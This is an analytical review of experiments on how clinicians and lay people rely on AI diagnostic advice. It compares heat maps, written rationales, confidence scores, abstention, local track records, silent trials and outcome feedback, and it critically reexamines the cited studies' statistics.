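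These heat maps did contain a sign of the error. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient whom the biased model wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia based on features of age, such as bone density. The map highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to notice that the coloured area is in the wrong place and work out what the model responded to there. If a rib is coloured, the model could have responded to bone density, a fracture or a fault in the image. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A sentence saying that the model had diagnosed pneumonia because of the patient's age would have been easier to understand, but the experiment did not test one.

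### Marked regions and typical examples

A later experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Each of 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated advice that was right six times and wrong twice. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which was a box around the region that supported the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, which was a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's own.

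| | Local explanation (box) | Global explanation (typical X-ray) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% | +7.5 |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 |

Assuming that physicians who erred after wrong advice had followed that advice, the boxes raised acceptance of right advice by 7.5 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 2.5 points. The difference between these increases (the interaction) is 5 points in favour of the boxes.

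The researchers reported a statistically significant interaction between the kind of explanation and the correctness of the advice (p = 0.01 after correction), but they tested it on accuracy, not acceptance. If the boxes had made physicians accept all advice more often, accuracy would have risen when the advice was right and fallen when it was wrong, which would also be an interaction. The test therefore doesn't establish that the boxes helped physicians tell right advice from wrong.

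Another of their measures combined how far physicians moved towards the advice with how quickly they did so, as a sign of reliance without verification. The boxes raised this measure by almost the same amount for right advice (1.37) and wrong advice (1.32), which suggests that they mostly made the advice more persuasive. Physicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ detectably between the two kinds of explanation, so they may not have noticed the effect.

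The physicians could look at the X-ray themselves, but how much this helped depended on the image. When the advice was congestion, 24 of 45 physicians correctly diagnosed pneumonia, but only 8 of 58 correctly diagnosed a rib fracture when the advice was a lung nodule. The rib fracture was also the hardest case to diagnose when the advice was correct. Nobody read the X-rays without advice or with unexplained advice, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes the advice or its explanation caused.

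### Written rationales for lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations, including written rationales, with a bare prediction in two experiments, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

The lay participants looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The model was right about ten and wrong about two. Every participant saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was a heat map, a set of similar images or a written rationale from the language model GPT-4V. On their own, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The model changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

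| | Model right | Model wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes the published version, reports a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% with written rationales.

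Each explanation increased both the accuracy gained from right predictions and the accuracy lost from wrong ones. Compared with the prediction alone, the written rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. Because the question had only two answers, this means people accepted right predictions 4.8 points more often and wrong ones 6.5 points more often. The interaction, which is the first increase minus the second, was −1.7 points for the written rationale, +0.2 for heat maps and −0.1 for similar images. All three explanations made people more likely to accept the model's predictions without noticeably helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

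Written rationales still produced the highest overall accuracy, because the model was right five times out of six. If the gains and losses stayed the same, rationales would beat predictions alone whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3).

Defects in the written rationales did not deter readers. Three dermatologists had scored every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the model was right, the advantage of written rationales was most noticeable among low-quality explanations, where rationales led heat maps by 11.7 points and similar images by 9.2. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

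GPT-4V applied real diagnostic criteria to ambiguous features more often than it invented features, which it seldom did. It classified one unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, with the rationale that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but a lay reader would find it hard to judge whether this mole was asymmetrical enough to matter.

An image model classified the photograph, and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for the result. GPT-4V would have produced reasons for either "melanoma" or "mole", whichever the image model had predicted, so readers had little reason to expect weaker arguments for wrong predictions. The researchers add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident.

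### The physicians' apparent resilience

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions, with no patient history, and typed up to three diagnoses in order. On their own, they put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three in 16.1%. With the model's help, the first figure rose by 21.5 percentage points and the second by 43.5.

Showing physicians only the prediction raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis the most, by 25.8 points, and showing them written rationales raised it the least, by 17.7 points. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), so the experiment does not show that rationales made physicians improve less.

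When the model was wrong, its advice had almost no effect on physicians' accuracy with any of the four kinds of output. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the model's errors. Xu's explanation, quoted by Zewe, is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the model against her training, while a non-expert uses the model's explanation to form an opinion.

Physicians may have resisted the model's wrong diagnoses, but accuracy is a poor test of this when they are right only 11.5% of the time without the model. A physician who is already wrong can switch to the model's wrong answer without losing accuracy, so accuracy falls only when a physician who was right at first switches. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions. If their unaided accuracy on those cases was 11.5%, they would have been right at first in only about 44 of them, or about 11 for each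 kind of output. To show that physicians resisted the wrong diagnoses, Xu and colleagues would need to report how often physicians adopted them.

The physicians were also reluctant to accept correct predictions. The model was right about 79% of the time, but physicians using it ranked the right diagnosis first in only 33% of cases. So when the model was right, they ranked its diagnosis first at most about four times in ten. They included the right diagnosis among their three in about 60% of all cases, which suggests that many kept their own diagnosis first and added the model's below it. That is a sensible way to use uncertain advice, but a clinician who has to choose one treatment cannot always hedge this way.

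One result does favour written rationales. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with rationales than with no model (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08, p = 0.018). When the model was wrong, rationales were the only kind of output that did not weaken this match. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the rationales and so thought harder about them. A physician who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague, which would help patients even if the rationale did not improve her first answer.

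### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

Written rationales did better in a 2026 experiment with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each (2,020 assessments in total). The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis.

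A control group worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, the differential diagnosis listed five possibilities with reasons, and the step-by-step rationale explained the reasoning behind one diagnosis. The table shows ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation was correct.

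| | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy (first diagnosis) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no support | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists did clearly better than when working alone only if the model gave a step-by-step rationale (95% confidence interval for the gain, 5.3 to 19.2 points). They also did 7.2 points better with the rationale than with the standard output (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points better than with the differential diagnosis (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues attribute these gains to the rationale helping radiologists judge whether the model was right.

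Some of the gain probably came from better advice. The researchers prompted GPT-4 differently for each format, which changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. In one case, a woman with a mass behind a blind eye had a melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step rationale gave that diagnosis, but the differential diagnosis put metastatic carcinoma first and did not list melanoma, so radiologists in that group had worse advice.

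The step-by-step version was right about one more case out of 20 than the standard output. One extra case can raise a radiologist's accuracy by at most 5 points, so better advice could account for most of the 7.2-point difference but not all. The step-by-step version was right about three more cases than the differential diagnosis. Those three cases could raise accuracy by as much as 15 points, enough to account for the whole 9.7-point difference.

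Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step rationales than with the other two formats. But when they kept only cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step rationales had no significant advantage. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step rationales, 95.8% with differential diagnoses and 89.6% with the standard output. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the model's support made the most difference.

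Step-by-step explanations do not seem to have helped radiologists catch errors. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with these explanations and between 25% and 31% with the standard output. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was incorrect (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). They seem to have judged the diagnosis itself, since checking the reasoning should have made them less likely to follow a diagnosis that came with a faulty explanation.

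The differential diagnosis stands out more because radiologists followed most of its wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. The comparison is imperfect because the formats were wrong about different cases. The seven wrong first choices on the lists may have been harder to recognise as wrong than the four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step version.

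### Misleading explanations for medical students

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 medical students, who had much less knowledge. They randomly assigned the students to answer questions with correct explanations from a language model, misleading ones or none. According to Solan (2026), in *Study*, the students had finished their foundational courses but not started their main hospital placements. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The misleading explanations were plausible and often used accurate premises to reach a wrong conclusion.

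| | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Errors that matched the wrong answer promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Misleading explanations did substantial harm, while correct ones had no significant benefit. Both kinds raised students' confidence by about half a point. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both.

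Students given misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong option in about 64% of all their answers (91% of their answers were wrong, and 70% of those were the promoted option), compared with about 20% for students given no explanation. The effect varied widely between explanations. With the most persuasive ones, 82% of students chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of the group without explanations. With the less persuasive ones, the figures were 42% and 23%.

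Correct explanations raised students' accuracy by only 2 percentage points, less than misleading ones lowered it. Simple deference does not explain this difference, because students who followed whatever explanation they read should have gained about as much from correct explanations as they lost from misleading ones. The misleading explanations may have pointed more directly to an answer, or the students may have lacked the knowledge to get from a correct explanation to the right option. Without help they scored 21%, close to chance on five-option questions, so they had little knowledge for judging either kind of explanation.

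The experiment also had no group that saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the 12-point fall in accuracy combines the effects of the wrong advice and the explanation. Xu and colleagues separated the two effects in lay people, whose accuracy fell by 14.6 points with a wrong prediction alone and by a further 6.5 when it came with a written rationale.

### Why the findings disagree

The experiments differ in many ways at once, and the researchers assigned only some of those differences at random.

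| | Accuracy without help | Did some participants see the same errors without an explanation? | Was the order of presentation varied at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 73% | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | 11.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 78% in the cases where advice was equally right or wrong in every format | No, the standard output made different errors | No |
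| Teng and colleagues | 21% | No | No |

**Expertise.** Expertise offers at best some protection against bad advice, although it is the usual explanation for why some people resist it. Persuasive text was most harmful to lay people and medical students, but experienced participants were also misled. A biased model lowered the accuracy of the practising clinicians in Jabbour's study by 11 points, and the specialist radiologists in Spitzer's experiment followed most of the wrong first choices on the lists of five.

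Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and more of them were "deferential", which the researchers define as giving right answers only in cases where the model was right. When unaided accuracy is low, this definition mixes deference with lack of skill. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of being wrong in all of her two or three cases where the model was wrong, and so could count as deferential. Because the definition tends to select less accurate people, it also weakens the finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with.

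Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students benefited most from a model where their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not seem to reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful one. Both findings are plausible, because people who know little have more to gain from right advice and are less able to recognise wrong advice.

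Explanations can also help experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. The primary care physicians in Xu's study did not benefit from explanations, but they were not skin specialists and had a different task.

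**Ability to check the case.** Expertise may matter mainly because it lets people check an answer against the evidence. A dermatologist, unlike a lay person, knows how much asymmetry is normal in a mole. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* supports this idea with interviews about a model that determines how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let readers verify individual lesions on the scan and find local errors, but not evaluate how the model had combined the lesions into an overall classification.

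None of the five experiments varied participants' ability to check the model's output on its own. All five concerned present diagnoses, and participants could see at least some of the evidence. Even so, clinicians often missed errors, as did the nurses and physicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues. Even an expert cannot check a prediction about next month, so her position may be closer to that of Xu's lay participants. Researchers could test this by giving the same clinicians the same wrong outputs and randomly withholding the image or test result that would let them check.

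Whether an explanation seems to help can depend on how often the model is wrong in the experiment, as it did for the written rationales that Xu's lay participants read. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* included no wrong advice, so its positive result cannot show what the same annotations would do when the model is wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues and Xu and colleagues can separate the effect of the explanation from the quality of the advice because their participants saw the same kinds of right and wrong predictions with and without explanations. Spitzer and colleagues can do this only by statistical adjustment, because the step-by-step instruction to GPT-4 also produced more accurate diagnoses, whereas Xu and colleagues added rationales to predictions that stayed the same. This difference is a good reason not to treat their results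 as opposites.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to decide before seeing the model's output or to see it from the start. Both groups answered twice. Those who saw the output from the start answered the second time with it hidden, so that both groups had the same information and number of attempts. Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders for either lay people or physicians.

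Seeing the output first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential lay participants was 8.4 points higher on average, though the differences were not significant after adjustment. Among physicians who saw written rationales, the share was 19 points higher. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that even physicians can lose their resistance when they read a rationale before forming their own view. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is a difference of three or four people. The measure also counts some physicians who ignored the model as deferential.

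Whether clinicians see the model's advice before or after forming their own judgment may still matter when the model is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. If early advice has more influence, it should increase both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, and these effects could cancel out in the final accuracy of an experiment like Xu's. Clinicians who decided first would then avoid some of the model's errors but also miss out on some correct advice.

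## Other information that can calibrate trust

A clinician who can check neither an output nor its explanation can still consider how often similar outputs have been right. Developers can display this information as a confidence score or a warning, and hospitals can estimate it from their own patients' data. She can also add her own evidence by reaching a judgment before she looks at the model's output.

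### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that its output is right. The scores are accurate if outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A risk score, such as the triage nurse's 31%, is already such a probability.

Accurate confidence scores help clinicians decide how much to trust a model overall, but they help clinicians decide which outputs to doubt only if the scores vary. A model that is right 80% of the time could accurately label every output "80%", but a clinician couldn't use that label to tell which outputs are more likely to be wrong. If the model instead labelled half its outputs "95%" and half "65%", and both labels were accurate, she would know to scrutinize the second group more closely.

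Hospitals have to verify confidence labels because the labels are often wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research showing that modern neural networks tend to be poorly calibrated, with many errors among their high-confidence predictions. Scores that were accurate where the developer built the model can also become inaccurate at a hospital where the disease is rarer. To check the 80% label, a hospital collects the model's outputs at about 80% confidence for its own patients and counts how many were right. With 100 outputs, 72 to 88 right answers would be consistent with an accurate label. Narrowing that range to 76–84% takes nearly 400 outputs, and the hospital has to repeat the count for every other confidence level.

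Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested how clinicians respond to such scores. They asked 28 American professionals, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Participants first classified a set of images without help, then four sets of ten with suggestions from a model that was 81% accurate. The first of these four sets showed only the suggested diagnosis. The second added the probability of each diagnosis, the third marked where the tumour was, and the fourth also showed the model's certainty about different parts of the marked area. Participants rated their trust and agreement after every image.

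When the model's confidence was below 90%, participants' trust was 0.16 points lower than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.023), their agreement was 0.19 points lower (p = 0.005), and they took longer to decide. When its confidence was 90% or more, their trust was 0.10 points higher, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.169). The researchers nevertheless write in the abstract that high scores "substantially increased trust". Lower trust in low-confidence outputs is useful if those outputs are wrong more often, but the researchers did not compare trust in correct and incorrect outputs.

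Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence scores led to overreliance and made diagnoses less accurate, but the evidence for this is weak. They report a significant fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points with low confidence. These results imply margins of error that differ about thirtyfold, while the margins for trust are nearly equal, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. A companion paper, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), points to a different cause. Adding probabilities to the diagnosis left accuracy almost unchanged (p = 0.835), and accuracy fell by about 7 points only when the display also marked the tumour. Trust did not differ significantly between the four displays. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness could also have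 contributed to the fall in accuracy.

Other studies show that clinicians can accept a model's errors even when they see how uncertain its predictions are. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing the model's uncertainty scores. They agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to its wrong predictions. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, and clinicians cannot use the scores to detect errors that a model makes with high confidence. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers followed high- and low-confidence advice about equally often.

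Showing a model's uncertainty can increase clinicians' trust in it. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. Their average trust was 3.2 out of 5 without uncertainty information and 3.8 with it, and they finished each review about seven seconds sooner when they had it. The trust averages combine good and bad outlines, so they don't show whether trust became better calibrated.

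*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode only 1.7% of outputs with a stated confidence of 90 to 99%, compared with 33% of outputs overall. This pattern is desirable if high-confidence outputs were nearly always right, but clinicians' agreement does not prove that they were. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites some direct evidence that confidence scores help, a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical diagnoses were more accurate with a model that showed its confidence than with one that did not.

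*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which people accepted fewer answers when the language was hedged, but were no more accurate. A phrase such as "this may be sepsis" can lower trust in right and wrong outputs alike, especially if the software hedges every output.

### Warnings and abstention

A model can give a high confidence score for a patient unlike any in its training data, because it applies learned patterns to patients they may not fit. Developers can add a separate warning for such patients. A simple version measures how far the patient's recorded values are from those of the most similar training patients, and alerts the clinician when the distance passes a set limit. For example, a 92-year-old would trigger the warning if the developer trained the model on adults under 75.

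Such a warning helps only coarsely with discrimination, because it divides outputs into two groups. It can also miss the patients who matter most, such as someone with a rare disease and ordinary vital signs, because the distance depends only on what the record contains. Models also make errors on patients similar to those in the training data, so a nurse who is reassured by the absence of a warning may trust those outputs too much. And if a hospital treats many patients unlike those in the training data, the warning will appear so often that staff stop reading it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that hospitals count how often a model is used on patients it has no adequate basis for assessing before they let it influence care.

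Developers can go further and have the model abstain, withholding its recommendation when its confidence is low. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) supports abstention, arguing that clinicians have to verify every suggestion they receive and that wrong ones may bias them. Abstention also suits clinicians in a hurry, because it leaves them no colour or score to interpret.

Whether abstention improves decisions depends on how well clinicians do without the model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. It has high confidence on 600 of the questions and gets 540 of those right (90%). On the other 400, it gets 260 right (65%).

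| | Clinician right on 70% of the withheld cases | Clinician right on 55% of the withheld cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 600 shown, if she accepts them all | 540 | 540 |
| Right answers among the 400 withheld | 280 | 220 |
| Total | 820 | 760 |

Accepting every output would give 800 correct answers, so abstention helps only if the clinician is more accurate than the model on the cases that are difficult for it, and those may well be difficult for her too.

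Hospitals need to verify the threshold for abstention locally, for the same reason they need to verify confidence scores. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns that hospitals cannot simply adopt another site's threshold, and that tests on past data cannot replace monitoring for errors after launch.

### A track record from local patients

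A hospital can tell clinicians how often the model has been right. A single overall figure helps them decide how much to trust the model in general, while separate figures for groups of patients help them adjust that trust from one patient to another. For example, a nurse who knows that the model is right 85% of the time in patients under 65 and 68% of the time in those over 80 has reason to trust it less for the older group. She still cannot tell which of the patients over 80 it has got wrong.

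People do not necessarily make good use of information about a model's past accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that a model had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing its prediction. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. If the model was as accurate in the experiment as in the past, participants would have done far better by accepting every prediction. People may therefore rely too little on a model that is more accurate than they are, even when they have been told its accuracy.

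A model's track record can mislead clinicians if they have seen only a few of its suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated model. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. Ten correct suggestions in a row are weak evidence that a model is excellent, because a model that is correct only 80% of the time will produce such a run about once in nine attempts.

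The record also has to come from the stage of care at which clinicians will use the model. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUC of 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. A triage nurse sees patients before anyone has planned treatment, so the higher figure would lead her to trust the score too much.

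### How a hospital can see what a nurse cannot

A hospital can store every score and match it with what later happened to the patient, even if the patient moved to another ward or the nurse went home. It also sees enough patients to test a model's sensitivity much sooner than one nurse does. A nurse might need 86 shifts, but an emergency department with 200 patients a day would need about nine days.

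Hospitals can collect this evidence before anyone relies on the model by running a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for running these trials in pathology, describes them as testing a finished model on live patient data while hiding its predictions from clinicians. Because clinicians don't see the alarms, they can't respond with treatment that prevents the predicted outcome and makes a correct alarm look false. They still treat patients as usual, so the results show how well the model predicts outcomes under ordinary care.

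Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a model of this kind from January to June 2024 to predict how long each of 1,052 heart patients would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the researchers later compared the stored predictions with the actual stays, month by month. With about 175 patients a month, a model with a true accuracy of 80% could score 6 percentage points higher or lower in any month by chance. A hospital of this size would therefore need several months to detect a modest decline in accuracy, and even longer to detect one for a small group of patients.

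When a predicted outcome takes months or years to occur, hospitals can measure an earlier outcome that correlates with it, as *AI as an intervention* suggests. This speeds up the test, but a model could predict the early outcome well and the later one badly.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar test in the British National Health Service, where staff reviewed a model's hidden outputs afterwards and used the findings to choose its settings. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which describes a review led by the university's own researchers, reports that hospitals run these trials in very different ways and lack clear guidelines. A nurse who hears that a model "passed its silent trial"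 would therefore need to ask what the hospital measured.

Regulatory approval is a poor substitute for local testing. HealthDay (2026) reports an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% of the devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three devices for clinical effectiveness. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap in knowledge.

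Hospitals also have to keep measuring after launch, when patients, treatments and software change. This is harder than in a silent trial because clinicians now act on the alarms, which can change the outcomes the model predicted. A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the score for a random share of patients, as the Swedish ambulance trial did, but only while it is really unsure whether the score helps. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how organisations oversee models in use, found limited evidence of how they monitor, adapt and retire those models in practice.

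### Outcome feedback

A hospital that has collected outcomes can report them to the clinicians who made the decisions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared such feedback with explanations. The 1,511 online participants were not clinicians, but they had to make predictions they could not check. They read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw the estimate of a model that was about 79% accurate and could revise their own.

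Participants saw a global explanation, a local one or none. After each revised estimate, half of the groups also learned what the couple had done. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different participants and screens, and measured reliance by weight of advice.

Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller, inconsistent effects. Feedback made participants' estimates more accurate in the first experiment but had no clear effect on accuracy in the second (p = 0.369). Explanations did not detectably improve accuracy in either.

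Ahn and colleagues investigated why accuracy improved so little. With feedback, participants went beyond the model's estimate in 21.3% of cases, compared with 8.5% without feedback, and moved away from it in 6.6%, compared with 3.2%. Going somewhat beyond the estimate did no harm on average, but going far beyond it or moving away from it did. Participants also relied less on the model immediately after it had misled them, and their next estimates were worse.

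The participants probably reacted too strongly to single outcomes. Someone who has seen a model get 16 of 20 cases right and then watches it fail should lower her estimate of its accuracy from 80% to about 76% (16 out of 21). One failure gives her little reason to go against its advice on the next case. A hospital could reduce this problem by sending clinicians a monthly summary of many cases, though the experiment did not test summaries.

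Feedback can matter much more when a model is very bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This is good evidence that feedback improves overall calibration, at least when models differ this much. The models a hospital would choose between differ less, and smaller differences take many more cases to notice.

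Clinical evidence on outcome feedback is less direct. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Because all of them received this feedback, the experiment did not measure its effect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied feedback in working clinics, though the feedback was about the clinicians rather than the model. A model reviewed their decisions and warned them of possible errors, and over time they made fewer common mistakes even before a warning appeared. Clinicians can evidently learn from prompt, regular feedback at work. If a model repeatedly corrected them wrongly, they could adopt its errors in the same way.

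That study also shows how hard it can be to decide who was right. Two physicians independently judged the quality of care in 1,387 cases. Their agreement beyond chance on whether the clinician had made an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital that relies on one expert's opinion to mark a model's outputs right or wrong would give its staff unreliable feedback.

### Asking clinicians to judge the model

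Some researchers have tried to improve calibration without giving clinicians any new information. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) asked 20 physicians at a Japanese university to diagnose 20 cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians had three minutes to read a medical history and the model's list of ten possible diagnoses, and could then give up to three diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to consider whether the correct diagnosis was on the list and answer yes or no.

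The prompted physicians were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The experiment was small, and its results are compatible with anything from a gain in accuracy of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13.

The prompted physicians' judgements of the list were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They said the diagnosis was on the list in 87 of the 100 judgements where it was, but also in 64 of the 100 where it was not. Afterwards, they estimated that the model was right 72.5% of the time, while the unprompted physicians estimated 45%. That difference was not statistically significant either, but it gives no sign that the prompt made physicians more sceptical.

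When physicians judged the list correctly, they made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of cases, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues treat accurate judgement of the model as a contributor to accurate diagnosis. But accurate diagnosis could just as easily contribute to accurate judgement, because a physician who recognises appendicitis can see at once whether it is on the list. Physicians received a prompt to calibrate their trust but nothing to calibrate it with, and the researchers suggest that the lack of an objective indicator may have been the problem.

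### Deciding before seeing the output

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the model's gains some information from whether the two agree. If she is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the answers they agree on are right about 90% of the time. They disagree in 38 cases out of 100, and the model is right in 24 of those (63%). Disagreement therefore shows which outputs most need a second look, but if she has to choose at once, the model's answer is still more likely to be right.

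Clinicians who decide before seeing a model's answer still give up some correct answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers with and without a language model in 736 cases. Physicians adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and the model was right. They gave up their own answer in 35.4% of cases where they had been right and the model was wrong. Overall, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

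In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), participants made a preliminary diagnosis from images of the eye before they saw the model's. When the two differed, trainees changed their decision 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%. Of all the changes, 70.4% corrected an error, 6.3% replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* found a narrower margin between corrections and new errors. The model corrected 4.1% of the initial diagnoses made by inexperienced doctors and changed 1.5% from right to wrong.

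These gains show that the models' advice was useful, but not that deciding first helped. Testing that requires comparing clinicians who decide first with clinicians who see the output from the start. Xu and colleagues made this comparison and found no detectable difference in final accuracy.

Deciding before they see a model's output may also make clinicians overconfident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents classified mammograms, saw a model's output and then reconsidered. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually raising it. The study had no group that read the images twice without the model, so a second look alone may have made them more confident.

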